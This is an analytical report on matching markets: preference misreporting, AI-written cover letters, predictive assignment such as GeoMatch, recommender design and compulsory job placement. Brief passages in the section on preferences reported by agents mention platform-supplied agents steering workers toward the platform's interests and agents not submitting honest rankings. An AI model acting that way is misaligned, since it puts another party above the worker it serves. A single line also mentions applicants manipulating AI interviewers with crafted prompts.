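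Most of these mistakes made no difference, because the applicants would not have won a scholarship anyway. Of the 130 people who made one, between 3 and 10 lost funding as a result. But the researchers couldn't detect other kinds of misreporting from the lists, such as leaving out a favourite programme. When they surveyed applicants by telephone, only 29 of 53 who had made one of the visible mistakes admitted it, so surveys like Rees-Jones's probably understate the problem.

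Untruthful ranking can be much more common in laboratories. Only 26 percent of the parents whom Freer and colleagues tested ranked schools truthfully under deferred acceptance. However, fewer parents made mistakes that mattered under deferred acceptance than under the rules that were not strategy-proof.

### Why people misreport

People who expect to do badly misreport more often. In Israel, applicants whom no programme would accept were more than twice as likely to rank the scholarship wrongly. Applicants who explained their mistakes mostly said that their chances were slim or that they were trying to improve them.

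A weak position seems to cause some of this misreporting, apart from any difference in ability. Hassidim and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by the economist Shengwu Li in which people ranked four cash prizes under serial dictatorship, with random scores setting their priority. They estimate that people with the lowest score were about 37 percentage points more likely to misreport than people with the highest. Perhaps the low scorers treated the list like a set of applications, where skipping a hopeless one saves effort, even though ranking a hopeless choice first on a preference list doesn't reduce the chance of getting the others.

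Distrust of the clearinghouse explains little in the American case, since 97.3 percent of the students in Rees-Jones and Skowronek's study trusted the NRMP to run the algorithm honestly. Advice may matter more, since students who had taken advice from the NRMP's website were 10 percentage points more likely to rank correctly, after the researchers allowed for other differences. The study found no such association for advice from fellow students. But students chose their own sources of advice, so those who used the website may already have been more careful.

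Schnapp, Ulrich and colleagues (2020) surveyed 140 students at one medical school for *Misunderstanding the Match* and found that 63 percent would let their view of their own competitiveness influence their ranking of programmes at least moderately, which is a mistake under deferred acceptance. But in *Response to "Misunderstanding the Match"* (2021), the same researchers accept that an applicant may sensibly move a programme up after it shows strong interest, because programmes often know whom they can help most.

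This matters when training an AI system on old preference lists. If weaker applicants leave out programmes they want because they expect a rejection, a model will predict that similar applicants do not want those programmes. A recommender built on that model would then stop suggesting the programmes to such applicants, giving the next group even less reason to apply.

### Explaining the rule better

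Teaching people how the algorithm works may do little to help them understand whether they could gain by submitting a false list. *Describing Deferred Acceptance and Strategyproofness to Participants* (Gonczarowski, Heffetz and colleagues, 2024) tested five descriptions on 542 people, who then ranked four prizes in ten rounds against computerised players. One group learned to run deferred acceptance step by step, and 76 percent of them calculated a result correctly at the first attempt. But they scored only 56 percent on questions about whether a false list could help them, compared with 54 percent for people who had learned almost nothing about the algorithm.

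Another group learned a much shorter description. Other people's lists determine a *menu* of prizes you could get, and the rule gives you the one you ranked highest. Boris's menu contains Y and Z. Nothing he writes can add X to it, so a false list either makes no difference or leaves him with something worse than Y. People who read this kind of description scored 71 percent.

They were only somewhat more truthful, however, ranking the prizes in the true order 59 percent of the time, compared with 48 percent for those who had learned almost nothing. Behaviour varied much more with how well people understood the point. Most of those who scored above roughly 75 to 80 percent on the questions ranked truthfully in at least eight rounds out of ten. The researchers deliberately gave no advice, but a real clearinghouse can both explain the menu and tell people to rank jobs in the order they want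 them.

In an experiment by Cerrone and colleagues, more people ranked truthfully under efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance than under the ordinary version, although only the ordinary version is strategy-proof. The parents in the other experiment showed no such difference. These conflicting results don't justify giving up a rule under which applicants can safely be told to rank truthfully.

A safety net, such as a right to appeal, may also encourage applicants to rank their options truthfully. In *School Choice with Appeals* (2026), an experiment with 1,022 participants, a right to appeal raised the share of truthful lists from 28 to 39 percent. Deferred acceptance leaves less room for such an effect because applicants already do best by ranking truthfully.

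### Changing the facts instead of the ranking

Under a strategy-proof rule, applicants gain nothing by misstating their preferences, but many systems also consider marriage, children or health. People can then improve their chances by changing those circumstances or faking them.

Soviet commissions placed women with small children near the home of their husband or parents. They also gave couples who graduated together jobs in the same city or district. Gateway to Russia describes students using these rules to avoid moving, which infuriated officials. One Komsomol secretary in Leningrad mocked them with the line "I'd even agree to marry the monument of Peter the Great". Graduates could also be released because of illness, which gave them a reason to look for a sympathetic doctor.

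Employers could also ask for a graduate by name, often after the graduate had done a successful placement with them. Such a request could reflect better information than the commission had. But a graduate with a friend at a factory could try to get the same kind of request for a job that the factory did not need to fill.

Moladzbel reports that a graduate in Belarus who refuses an assignment owes 6 to 12 months' salary in compensation, and that people use sham marriages and fake jobs to escape. Their number is hard to estimate because a successful sham looks genuine in the records. Moladzbel adds that the shams burden other public institutions, which have to deal with marriages and jobs that exist only on paper.

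Catching these people would take intrusive investigations, which would also catch couples who married young for ordinary reasons. A better approach is to reduce the reward. The system can let people who want to stay in a city near a parent or partner rank jobs by place, and reserve special treatment for a few serious, easily verified circumstances. AI systems that use hundreds of personal facts to predict who belongs where also call for caution, because people may feel they have to alter or hide any fact that affects the result.

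### Cover letters after language models

A good cover letter used to be informative partly because it took work to write. Economists call this a *costly signal*. An employer can learn something from the effort itself if capable, interested workers find it easier or more worthwhile than others do. Language models remove most of that effort.

Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied how language models changed applications from programmers on Freelancer.com, where workers bid for short jobs and write a proposal for each one. They used a language model to measure how closely each proposal fitted the job. Before language models became common, a proposal that scored one standard deviation higher raised a worker's chance of being hired as much as cutting the bid by $26, when bids ranged from $30 to $250. Well-tailored proposals also predicted successful completion of the job.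 After language models spread, employers valued tailoring much less, and it no longer predicted success.

Galdin and Silbert then used the earlier data to simulate a market in which proposals carry no information. Employers hired workers from the most able fifth 19 percent less often and workers from the least able fifth 14 percent more often. Wages fell by 5 percent. Other facts about workers, such as their reputation on the site, explained only about 3 percent of the differences in ability. Employers therefore relied more on price, and more able workers tended to charge more.

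*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) measures what happened on the same site after it introduced a tool that writes a tailored proposal with one click. The data cover 5.8 million bids on about 114,000 jobs in 2023. Once the tool was available, the link between a tailored letter and a reply from the employer weakened by 52 percent. It weakened by 36 percent even for letters written without the tool. Employers couldn't see who had used it, so workers who still wrote their own letters got less credit for them.

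Employers turned to reputation instead. The link between reputation and replies became 22 percent stronger, which is bad for newcomers without reviews. But Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring, wages or completed jobs in the five months after the launch. Galdin and Silbert's simulation may therefore overstate the short-run losses, or the losses may take longer to appear. Both studies also concern small online jobs, whereas an employer filling a permanent post usually interviews people before deciding.

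Applicants can use a language model to invent a qualification or a reference as easily as to polish a real one. Shahidi and colleagues expect platforms to rely more on verified identities and credentials, which would let an employer confirm a degree without trusting the CV. They also warn that applicants could manipulate an AI interviewer with carefully worded prompts.

A language model used to screen applications may also favour text that resembles its own, which would give applicants who use the same model an advantage over those who write for themselves. Employers can test for this by submitting pairs of applications with identical facts, one in the applicant's own words and the other rewritten by the model. Because the facts are the same, any difference in scores comes from the style.

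### Preferences inferred from clicks and reported by agents

Many platforms infer what people want from searches, clicks and past applications instead of asking for a ranking. This saves effort, but a click is weak evidence. Someone may open an advertisement out of curiosity, or because the platform put it at the top of the page.

Workers who realise that their clicks affect what they see next will choose their clicks accordingly. A nurse who wants day shifts may avoid looking at the pay for night shifts, in case the site then offers her only night shifts. People may also hide interests that could count against them. Shahidi and colleagues describe how a company might infer from a woman's browsing or purchases that she is pregnant and offer her a lower salary. A platform can't promise workers that honesty is safe, as a clearinghouse can, unless it explains how it uses their clicks.

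AI agents could ask people directly about their preferences and then submit a ranking for them. But *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) points out that a strategy-proof rule makes honesty the best strategy without ensuring that participants recognise this or act on it. Designers shouldn't assume that an agent will submit an honest ranking either, and should test it under the rule it will face.

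An agent can also misreport a worker's preferences because it misunderstands them. If a worker says she wants "a short commute" and the agent takes this to mean under 20 minutes, it may rank a job she would love near the bottom. Shahidi and colleagues note that agents provided by the platform, which they call "bowling-shoe" agents, may also steer people towards what suits the platform or ignore options elsewhere. Workers should see the ranked list and be able to change it before the agent submits it.

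Agents could make it easier for job seekers to ask about what matters to them. Job seekers may not dare to ask about maternity leave, for example, because the question suggests that they plan to have a child. Shahidi and colleagues suggest that both sides could instruct their agents in advance to ask every legally permitted question and pass on only the relevant answers. The employer would then learn nothing about an applicant from her agent's question about maternity leave.

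### Limited signals, work samples and concrete questions

If writing an application no longer takes effort, a platform can make expressions of interest informative again by limiting how many each person can send. In many specialties, residency applicants can now attach a limited number of signals to their applications to show programmes that they are especially interested. Programmes use the signals to help decide whom to interview, but the matching algorithm does not use them.

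A signal is informative because an applicant who uses it on one programme can't use it on another. For the same reason, applicants have to use signals strategically, and would waste one on a programme that is certain to interview them anyway or one that never will. Programmes should therefore not assume that a signal means they are the applicant's first choice, and a clearinghouse should keep signals separate from the final preference lists. Giving applicants nearly as many signals as applications is also risky, because programmes may then ignore anyone who did not signal them, which would make signalling little more than an extra step in applying.

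Freelancer.com limits applications but sells the right to make more. When Cui and colleagues studied it, free members could make 6 bids a month, while those paying $8.95 could make 100 and use the AI writing tool. A free member's bid probably showed more interest in the job, but employers could not see which plan a worker had. A platform could give everyone the same small number of priority applications and label them for employers.

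Signals show interest, but employers also need evidence of ability. A short work sample can provide it, especially for newcomers with no reputation. The employer or a testing body has to verify who did the work, either by supervising it or by asking the applicant to explain and change it afterwards. If the job will involve using AI, it makes sense to allow it in the sample too. Samples take time, so employers should request them only from applicants they are seriously considering, and pay for any that take more than an hour or two.

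Asking about concrete choices helps reveal people's preferences. Most people will find it easier to say whether they would take a particular job 40 minutes away over a lower-paid one nearby than to rate how much they value commuting. The number of questions is manageable. Twenty jobs make 190 possible pairs, but a program can rank them with at most 69 comparisons if it adds each job to a sorted list by repeatedly halving the range where the job could belong. Using a model to predict the easy answers can reduce this further, leaving only the doubtful ones to ask about, and repeating a question later can show whether the answer holds.

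Such questions can also catch mistakes. The Israeli website warned applicants whose lists were incomplete, but many ignored the warning. It could instead have asked, "If this department offered you the same place with a scholarship, would you turn the scholarship down?" Few people would say yes, and those who did could leave their list as it was.

When software infers a worker's profile, the worker should be able to read it in ordinary words, see what each inference came from and correct it. A worker might delete "prefers night shifts" after learning that it came from three clicks in one evening. But if employers can see the profile, workers will edit it to impress them. The platform should keep workers' preferences private and show employers only the facts each worker chooses to share.

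## Using predictions to rank, recommend or assign

A matching system can combine workers' preference lists with estimates of how well they would do in each job. Employers can use these estimates to decide whom to interview, platforms to decide which vacancies to show, and governments to decide where to send people.

### A model and an optimiser

A predictive matcher has two parts. A statistical model, trained on the records of earlier workers, estimates how each new worker would fare in each job or place. An *optimiser*, a program, then searches for the assignment with the highest total score, within limits such as the number of posts in each place.

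Suppose two workers need somewhere to live and work, and towns P and Q each have room for one. The model estimates each worker's chance of finding a job.

| | Town P | Town Q |
|---|---|---|
| Worker 1 | 60% | 50% |
| Worker 2 | 55% | 20% |

If worker 1 goes to P and worker 2 to Q, the expected number employed is 0.60 + 0.20 = 0.80. If they swap, it is 0.50 + 0.55 = 1.05. The optimiser therefore sends worker 1 to Q, where worker 1 is less likely to be employed. A lottery for the two towns would have given worker 1 an average chance of 55 percent and worker 2 an average of 37.5 percent. Compared with the lottery, the optimiser lowers worker 1's chance by 5 percentage points and raises worker 2's by 17.5.

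The total rises because the choice of town matters much more for worker 2, whose chances differ by 35 points, than for worker 1, whose chances differ by 10. The model has to predict these differences accurately. A model could predict very well who will find work and still be useless for matching if it can't predict where each person would do best.

### Adding workers' preferences

The totals so far leave out what the workers want. Suppose worker 1 wants to live in P, and worker 2 wants Q because her sister lives there. The designer could add a bonus, w, to the total for each worker who gets their preferred town. Giving both workers their choice then scores 0.80 + 2w, against 1.05 for the other assignment, so the optimiser chooses it if w is above 0.125. The designer has to decide whether living in the preferred town is worth more than 12.5 percentage points of a worker's chance of a job.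 If both workers want P, either assignment gives one of them their choice, so the bonus doesn't affect the result.

In *Improving refugee integration through data-driven algorithmic assignment* (2018), Bansak, Ferwerda and colleagues proposed using a weighted average of this kind to place refugees, but noted that governments had no systematic data on where refugees wanted to live. The Immigration Policy Lab, where they work, later designed a mechanism that combines preferences with predicted outcomes. Governance Platform's *ReMatch Report Interim Evaluation* (2024) describes a scheme that asked Ukrainian refugees for their preferences. Its algorithm was based mainly on the participants' weighted preferences, and also used information from towns about housing, schools and jobs.

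Under a weighted total, workers who are asked how strongly they prefer a town can gain by exaggerating, so honest workers lack the protection that deferred acceptance gives them.

A veto is simpler, but if worker 1 uses it to refuse Q, the total falls back to 0.80 and worker 2 is worse off. If both workers refuse Q, one of them is left without a placement. The designer could limit the veto to towns where a worker's chances are more than, say, 15 percentage points below their chances in their best town. Worker 1 would have to accept Q, but worker 2 could refuse it. This rule keeps the full gain in the example while limiting what anyone has to give up for others.

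### From recommendation to assignment

How much a prediction affects a worker depends on who acts on it. A job seeker can ignore a bad recommendation, and the main harm is missing a better vacancy. An employer's ranking is harder to escape, because a candidate near the bottom may never learn that software put them there. An assignment affects the worker most, since a mistake can last as long as the worker is bound to the job.

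Each use also needs a different prediction. A job seeker needs to know which vacancies are worth an application, and an assigning body needs to know how much each person's prospects vary between places. An employer wants to know who will do the job well, but its records may show only whom it hired. A model trained on those records learns to reproduce past recruiters' decisions, including their mistakes.

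AI can also collect better information before anyone ranks the candidates. In *Voice AI in Firms* (2025), Jabarian and Henkel randomly assigned 70,000 applicants for customer service jobs to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Human recruiters made all the hiring decisions. AI interviews led to 12 percent more job offers, 18 percent more people starting work and 17 percent more people still employed after 30 days, so the extra recruits seem to have stayed at about the same rate as the others. This is good evidence for letting AI conduct interviews in high-volume recruitment, though the study didn't test whether AI should also score the answers.

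### GeoMatch and the winner's curse

The best evidence on assigning people by prediction comes from refugee placement, because many governments already decide where refugees will live. GeoMatch, the Immigration Policy Lab's software, recommends a region for each refugee household. The Swiss government has used it since 2020 and an American resettlement agency since 2023, according to the Global Compact on Refugees' *GeoMatch*.

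The software trains a separate model for each region, using data on refugees who went there in the past. It then combines the predictions for each household's members, which the 2018 version did by estimating the chance that at least one adult would find work. If two adults have chances of 30 and 20 percent in some region, the household's chance there is 1 − (0.70 × 0.80), or 44 percent. The optimiser then assigns households to regions without exceeding any region's capacity.

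Bansak and colleagues tested the method on past arrivals. For 919 refugees who came to the United States in the third quarter of 2016, it raised expected employment from 34 to 48 percent. For 888 who came to Switzerland in 2013, it raised expected employment in the third year from 15 to 26 percent. These gains are estimates, because the test did not actually move anyone. The same models that chose the new regions also estimated how well the refugees would have done there.

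Assigning people to the option with the highest predicted outcome can make it look as if there are gains when there are none. Suppose a refugee has a 40 percent chance of work in every region, but errors in the model produce estimates ranging from 34 to 47 percent. The optimiser picks the region with 47 percent, and the predicted gain is seven points. Statisticians call this the *winner's curse*, because the winning option tends to be one that the model overrated.

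*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) tested the 2018 method on an artificial refugee population in which no assignment could do better than chance. The method still reported gains of around 60 percent. The paper also shows that the usual safeguards can fail. For example, using separate data to choose and evaluate assignments can fail because two models can make the same kind of mistake even if they learn from different people. Of 55 recent papers in the journal *Management Science* that reported benefits from data-driven decisions, 53 relied on a model to evaluate those benefits.

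The GeoMatch team responded in *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices* (Bansak, Paulson and colleagues, 2026). One method counted only refugees whom the American agency happened to have sent where the algorithm would have, and gave more weight to those in places the agency rarely used. This avoids using the model's predictions to estimate the gains, but few refugees qualify, so the estimate is imprecise.

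On the 2018 data, the original method estimated a gain of 13 points, and three methods that use real outcomes estimated gains of 10 to 14 points. The 95 percent confidence intervals for two of those three estimates included zero. On newer data, the method that avoids predictions estimated a gain of 4 points, with an interval from −7 to 16. Most of the other versions gave statistically significant gains. The American gains are therefore probably real, but their size can't be estimated with much confidence using these methods.

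### The Swiss trial

In September 2026 the same team published the first randomised trial of such a system, *AI-based matching improves refugee employment in a double-blind randomized trial* (Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues, 2026). Between January 2020 and June 2023, officials placing refugees in Switzerland's 26 cantons, or regions, saw one recommended canton for each household. GeoMatch chose the canton for a random half of households, and the software drew one at random for the rest. Random assignment is roughly how Switzerland normally places refugees with no special reason to be in a particular canton. Neither the officials nor the refugees knew which method had produced the recommendation.

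The groups had equal numbers of places for each canton and nationality group. GeoMatch could therefore succeed only by changing who went to each canton, not by sending more people to cantons with plenty of jobs.

Across 2,000 households, adults in the random group worked in 22.3 percent of the months in their first three years. GeoMatch raised this by 2.2 percentage points, or less than one extra month of work per adult, with a confidence interval (0.05 to 4.33) that barely excludes zero. The effect grew over time. In the 36th month, 47.7 percent of households in the random group had someone working, and GeoMatch raised this share by 5.2 percentage points.

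The households placed in 2020 and 2021 showed no measurable gain, while for those placed in 2022 and 2023 the share of months worked rose by 3.9 percentage points. Bansak and colleagues attribute the difference to the pandemic. The early models were trained on data from a labour market in which restaurants and hotels were open, and during the pandemic the cantons they ranked highest were no better than those they ranked somewhat lower. This explanation is plausible, and the team had warned in its published plan that the pandemic might weaken the predictions. But the plan did not specify a comparison between these years, so the higher figure is less certain than the overall one.

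| | Usual placement | With GeoMatch | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss simulation (2018), employed in third year | 15% | 26% | 11 points |
| Swiss trial, adults employed in 36th month | 44.8% | 49.4% | 4.6 points |

In absolute terms, the gain in the trial was a little under half the simulated gain. The relative gain fell from 73 percent to about 10 percent, mainly because far more refugees were working by the time of the trial. The simulation could also send a nationality group to the cantons where that group did well, which the trial's quotas ruled out, and it could place a whole year's arrivals at once instead of one household at a time.

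A fairer check compares actual outcomes with the model's predictions for the placements it recommended. For the 2022 and 2023 households, it predicted a gain of 3.0 points, close to the actual gain of 3.9. It also predicted a gain for the two earlier years, but none appeared. An agency can only discover such a failure if it keeps placing some people without the algorithm. The discovery may also come late, because GeoMatch predicts employment over three years. Bansak and colleagues suggest also tracking outcomes that are available sooner.

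The trial compares GeoMatch with a random draw, so it doesn't show that the software would do better than officials who had interviewed the refugees, or than refugees who chose for themselves. GeoMatch also had little data, since the Swiss register did not record education, occupation, work experience or ability in the local language. A system or a human adviser with those facts might do better.

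Officials had the final say, but they accepted the recommended canton in 97.3 percent of cases when it was drawn by lot and 96.5 percent when GeoMatch chose it to fit the refugee. They worked from records without meeting anyone, so they may have had little reason to object. Still, designers can't assume that human approval will catch a bad recommendation.

Bansak and colleagues assume the software costs 50 Swiss francs per adult to run, and estimate that the government gains about 27 times as much from the extra work, through lower benefit payments and added taxes. This leaves out the cost of developing the system and any harm to refugees who would rather have lived elsewhere. Switzerland considers their wishes only in narrow cases, such as close family ties or health needs. Few can correct a bad placement by moving, because the law restricts moves between cantons. Only 5.4 percent of households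 in the random group had a member living outside the assigned canton at any point in the three years.

### What refugees and officials could contest in the Netherlands

The Dutch reception agency, COA, began its own GeoMatch project in 2021. *GeoMatch/MisMatch* (Alajak, Burnazoglu and colleagues, 2026) is based on 35 documents obtained through freedom of information requests. It includes no interviews with refugees or staff, so it can show what the procedure was but not how people used it.

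Before GeoMatch, a COA employee interviewed each refugee and drafted a recommendation for one of 35 regions. Now GeoMatch suggests three regions after the interview, and the employee can add up to three more. Another official picks the region from the combined list. The employee cannot see which facts led to a suggestion, because COA agreed with the developers not to give staff the charts showing what the models rely on.

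The software's suggestions are difficult to object to. An employee may know that a refugee has cousins in Utrecht or ten years' experience as a welder, but can't tell whether the software used that information, and can't explain the suggestion to the refugee. COA's website says that a computer estimates people's chances of work in different regions. Alajak and colleagues found little on the site about how the computer makes these estimates, and nothing about a right to opt out. The refugee has no direct say in the final choice.

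They also criticise the models' training data. The Dutch data count a refugee as a success after even one day of work in the first year, whereas the Swiss version counted months of work. The developers also removed people who had moved to another region, because it was unclear which region to credit for their later jobs. About 20 percent of refugees in the Netherlands relocate. Some of them presumably leave because the first region suited them badly, and their cases are the most important ones to include in the training data.

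Other parts of the critique are weaker. Alajak and colleagues conclude from the developers' charts that age, sex and nationality influence the predictions more than work experience does, and that the models strongly associate being male with finding work. Such charts show how much a model relies on a fact, but not whether the fact raises or lowers the prediction, or how the recommendations would change without it. The developers projected savings of €5.3 million a year, falling to €4.5 million if the models ignored sensitive facts such as religion and ethnicity. Alajak and colleagues take the difference as a sign that ethnic profiling is central to the system, but about 85 percent of the projected savings would remain, which is a good argument for leaving those facts out.

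According to Utrecht University's *COA uses algorithm to place status holders across the country*, COA plans to introduce the system on a large scale, while the researchers want it to stop using the system at least until outsiders can audit it properly. An inexpensive first step would be to show employees and refugees the estimates for all 35 regions. A refugee could then see that moving near a cousin would lower the estimated chance of work from, say, 42 to 39 percent, and argue that the move was worth it.

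### Bias in learned scores

A model can be less accurate for some groups than for others even if nobody intended it. In *Beyond Proxy Variables*, Strasser Ceballos, Novotny and Kern tested a model with GeoMatch's set of predictors on a survey of refugees who came to Germany in 2016 and 2017. Among refugees who found work, the model was considerably less likely to have predicted it for women, people born in Iraq and members of less common religions.

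In an assignment system, this error can keep people from getting a good place. If a model predicts that a woman will struggle everywhere, its estimates for her best and worst regions will differ little. The optimiser will then give the places that suit her to people whose estimates vary more, as it gave P to worker 2.

Deleting a person's sex from the data may not help much, since other facts can reveal it. Strasser Ceballos and colleagues had more success replacing such facts with the circumstances they often stand for, including whether the person had children, had worked full-time before and intended to work. This narrowed the gaps between groups without making the predictions less accurate. However, it requires asking refugees for more personal information, and those who know that their answers affect where they will live have a reason to say they intend to work.

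Errors in software that ranks candidates for employers can be more persistent, because the employer never sees how well the rejected candidates would have done. If a firm has rarely hired anyone over 50, its records contain few older employees who succeeded, and a model trained on them may keep ranking older applicants low. The firm then hires few of them and collects little evidence that the rankings were wrong. One remedy is to interview a small random sample of the candidates ranked low. The firm should also compare error rates by group among the people it hires, though this comparison leaves out everyone it rejected.

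### Jobs people like and jobs they can get

The problem is different for developers of job recommenders, who must decide what makes a good recommendation. They usually train recommenders to predict clicks, applications or hires, because websites record these. *A Job I Like or a Job I Can Get* (Bied, Caillou and colleagues, 2026) works out what a recommender should predict to benefit the job seeker.

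In their model, applying takes effort and rejection hurts. People therefore apply only if a job is attractive enough to justify the risk. The value of showing someone a vacancy depends on how likely they are to get the job if they apply, and on how much better off they would be with it. The second part is hard to observe, but the chance that someone applies gives a clue to it, since people are more likely to apply for jobs well above their minimum. If a is the chance that the person applies and p is the chance that an application succeeds, a vacancy's value is proportional to

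p × −ln(1 − a).

Four invented vacancies show how much the choice of target matters.

| Vacancy | Chance of applying | Chance of success if they apply | Chance of a hire | Value to the job seeker (× 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Museum guide | 70% | 1% | 0.7% | 12 |
| Gardener | 60% | 3% | 1.8% | 27 |
| Warehouse worker | 10% | 20% | 2.0% | 21 |
| Night cleaner | 1% | 40% | 0.4% | 4 |

A recommender trained on applications would rank the museum job first, one trained on hires would rank the warehouse job first, and one based only on the chance of success would rank night cleaning first. The gardening job has the highest value because the person wants it and has some chance of getting it. But when people apply to very few of the vacancies they see, −ln(1 − a) is almost equal to a, so ranking by the chance of a hire gives nearly the same order as ranking by value.

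Bied and colleagues tested these ideas with the French public employment service. They started with one system that compared vacancies with what job seekers had said they wanted, and another that predicted which vacancy would lead to a hire. The systems' recommendations rarely matched, and on average the second system's top-ranked vacancy came 2,027th in the first system's ranking.

In March 2022, 18,947 job seekers each viewed ten recommendations produced by a randomly chosen method. One method selected the half of the vacancies with the best hiring prospects, then ranked them by stated preferences. It got the highest ratings, and about 15 percent more clicks than ranking by preferences alone. In June 2023 the researchers tested improved systems on 30,973 people. One system predicted applications, and another combined information about hires, applications and preferences. Each produced about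 twice as many applications as the preference-based list.

The researchers then used these results to estimate each system's value to job seekers. The combined system was slightly better than the application-based one and close to the best possible ranking. Both systems were far better than the two original ones. A developer who can only predict applications would therefore lose little, at least in this setting.

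This measure of welfare depends on the model being right about how people decide. The model assumes, for example, that job seekers know their chances of being hired. If a woman does not apply because she wrongly expects a rejection, the measure counts the job as one she doesn't much want. The trials also could not show whether recommendations helped anyone find work sooner. Every group received recommendations, and in most groups fewer than one in a thousand of the vacancies shown led to a hire.

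A much larger French trial did measure employment. Behaghel, Dromundo and colleagues (2024), in *The Potential of Recommender Systems on the Labor Market*, studied 800,297 job seekers from November 2019. Two thirds were assigned to get up to three emails naming firms that seemed likely to hire in their occupation. About 19 percent of the comparison group found a job within four months, and the emails raised this by less than 0.1 percentage points, which could easily be chance. Three emails are a weak treatment. They did lead some people to apply to the recommended firms, but more clicks and applications do not necessarily mean more jobs.

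### Crowding and displacement

Most recommenders rank vacancies separately for each person. Suppose ten people are looking for work and ten employers, one of them a bakery, have one vacancy each. If nobody else applied, each person would have a 30 percent chance of being hired by the bakery and a 20 percent chance at any other employer. The recommender sends all ten people to the bakery, and its predictions add up to three hires, but the bakery can hire only one person. Sending one person to each employer would result in an expected 0.30 + 9 × 0.20 = 2.1 hires.

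Behaghel and colleagues tested for crowding by recommending some firms to an average of 42 people and others to an average of 84. Applications to the first group of firms led to a hire 0.74 percent of the time, compared with 0.64 percent for the second group. The difference was only marginally significant, but their system already tried to avoid crowding, so an ordinary recommender could do worse.

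The simplest correction is to cap the number of people who see each vacancy near the top of their list. A platform can also lower a vacancy's score as applications arrive, or raise the scores of vacancies that few people have seen. A more thorough method, which Bied and colleagues mention but did not use in their trials, is to choose everyone's recommendations together, balancing the quality of each match against the number of people sent to the same employer. The platform then has to decide who sees the best vacancies. If it always favours the people with the highest predicted chances, those who already struggle to find work will be shown the worse vacancies.

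Even without crowding, one person's new job may be a job that someone else would have had. An ordinary trial can miss this *displacement*. If an employer hires Ana because of a recommendation and turns down Boris, who got none, recommendations look successful in the trial although total employment has not changed. The Swiss refugee trial has this weakness because its two groups looked for work in the same local labour markets, even though they had separate places in each canton.

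Researchers can measure displacement by giving recommendations to most job seekers in some areas and few in others. If people without recommendations do worse where most of their competitors have them, some of the recipients' gain has come at their expense. *Path2Work* (Ahrens et al., 2026) describes a Swiss trial that uses this design to test an online job platform for refugees. The trial varies the share of people treated across 101 labour market areas and covers about 70,000 refugees. It began in March 2025 and runs until the end of 2027.

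### Dispatching gig work

A gig platform that sends drivers to customers solves a small assignment problem many times an hour. Suppose driver A is two minutes from the first customer and three from the second, while driver B is four minutes from the first and nine from the second. Sending the nearest driver, A, to the first customer leaves B for the second, for a total wait of 2 + 9 = 11 minutes. Software that plans both trips together sends B to the first customer and A to the second, which cuts the total to 4 + 3 = 7 minutes but makes the first customer wait two minutes longer.

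Dispatch is easier to evaluate than refugee placement because the results arrive within minutes. A company can alternate two rules every hour in the same city and compare the results. Switching the whole city at once also deals with displacement, since all competing drivers are under the same rule.

The result depends on what the company includes in the total. If it includes only customers' waiting time, nothing in it discourages sending a driver on a long unpaid trip to a pickup. Predicting which drivers will accept can make this worse. Software designed to get quick acceptances would offer the least attractive trips to the drivers who rarely refuse, and they may be the ones who most need the money. A company could guard against this by including drivers' hourly earnings in the total and checking whether the drivers who accept the most trips earn less per hour.

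## Filling posts that few people want

Some posts stay empty however well a system recommends and matches, because hardly anyone would accept them. The usual example is a job in a rural hospital. People nearby need a doctor even if no doctor wants to move there, and this is the problem that most often leads governments to compel people to take jobs.

The Soviet Union was an early case of compulsory service, and *Designing financial-incentive programmes for return of medical service in underserved areas* lists many others. In 1936 Mexico made six months of rural service a condition of graduating in medicine, and it later extended this to a year. Cuba, Ecuador and Bolivia adopted similar rules, and Nigeria has had a compulsory service corps for graduates in every subject since 1973.

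### Why no stable algorithm can fill them

A market can have several stable matches, but choosing a different one can't fill more rural posts. Economists proved in the 1980s that if each doctor ranks individual hospitals, every hospital gets the same number of doctors in every stable match. *On the Allocation of Residents to Rural Hospitals* (Roth, 1986) showed that a hospital with an empty place also gets the same doctors in every stable match. These results are known as the *rural hospitals theorem*.

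The earlier market with Boris, Chen and employers X and Y has two stable matches, and the workers swap employers between them. If a rural hospital, R, joins the market and both workers rank it last, R is empty in both matches. If an official sent Boris to R, either X or Y would have a vacancy, and Boris and that employer would both prefer to be matched with each other.

The proof is short when each hospital has one place. Let M be the stable match that doctors like best, and N any other stable match. Every doctor does at least as well in M, so anyone who has a job in N also has one in M. Every hospital does at least as well in N, so any hospital that has a doctor in M also has one in N. So at least as many doctors have jobs in M as in N, and at least as many posts are filled in N as in M. But in any match the number of employed doctors equals the number of filled posts, so these totals are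 all the same. Since every post filled in M is also filled in N, the same posts are empty in both matches.

Unpopular posts fill when applicants outnumber posts and would rather take a bad one than have none. The American Match had nearly 7,000 more applicants than first-year posts in 2026, which is probably one reason so few posts were still vacant after its second round. Doctors can be choosier where they are scarce.

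The theorem assumes that the rankings and the number of posts are fixed. A government that wants a doctor in the village must therefore change what doctors want, cut the number of posts elsewhere, or order a doctor to go and stop them from leaving for a hospital that would hire them.

### Limiting places in popular regions

Japan caps the number of medical residents in each region. Its residency match uses deferred acceptance, but officials first divide each region's cap among its hospitals, as *Matching with regional constraints* (2025) explains. Dividing the cap this way can leave places unfilled. Suppose a region may take ten residents and has two hospitals, A and B. Each has room for ten but a limit of five. Seven doctors would accept only A, and three would accept only B. A takes five and B takes three, so two doctors have no place although the region is two below its cap. If the hospitals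 could share the cap, A could take all seven.

Even under a well-designed cap, a city hospital and a doctor it had to turn away would still prefer to be matched with each other, and *Refined Computational Complexities of Hospitals/Residents Problem with Regional Caps* (2021) notes that there may be no stable match that respects the caps. The government therefore has to be able to block private deals, which is easier if it licenses or funds the posts. A cap also only limits where doctors can go, so someone who misses a place in Tokyo may prefer another large city, or another career, to a village.

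Hospitals might also give up some places voluntarily. The theorem assumes that the market runs only once, but hospitals recruit every year, and *Stability in Repeated Matching Markets* (2020) shows that this gives some of them a reason to cooperate. A hospital may hire fewer residents this year if that affects how it fares in later years. In the model, however, some hospitals would not respond to any such arrangement.

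### Placement in Belarus

Belarus has kept a general system of compulsory placement. According to Moladzbel, a youth organisation that campaigns against it, graduates of state-funded full-time courses must work for one to five years wherever the placement commission sends them. The duty also covers graduates who paid for part of their course if they held a state-funded place for more than half of it. Colleges collect requests from employers in advance, but graduates learn their options only a month before the commission decides.

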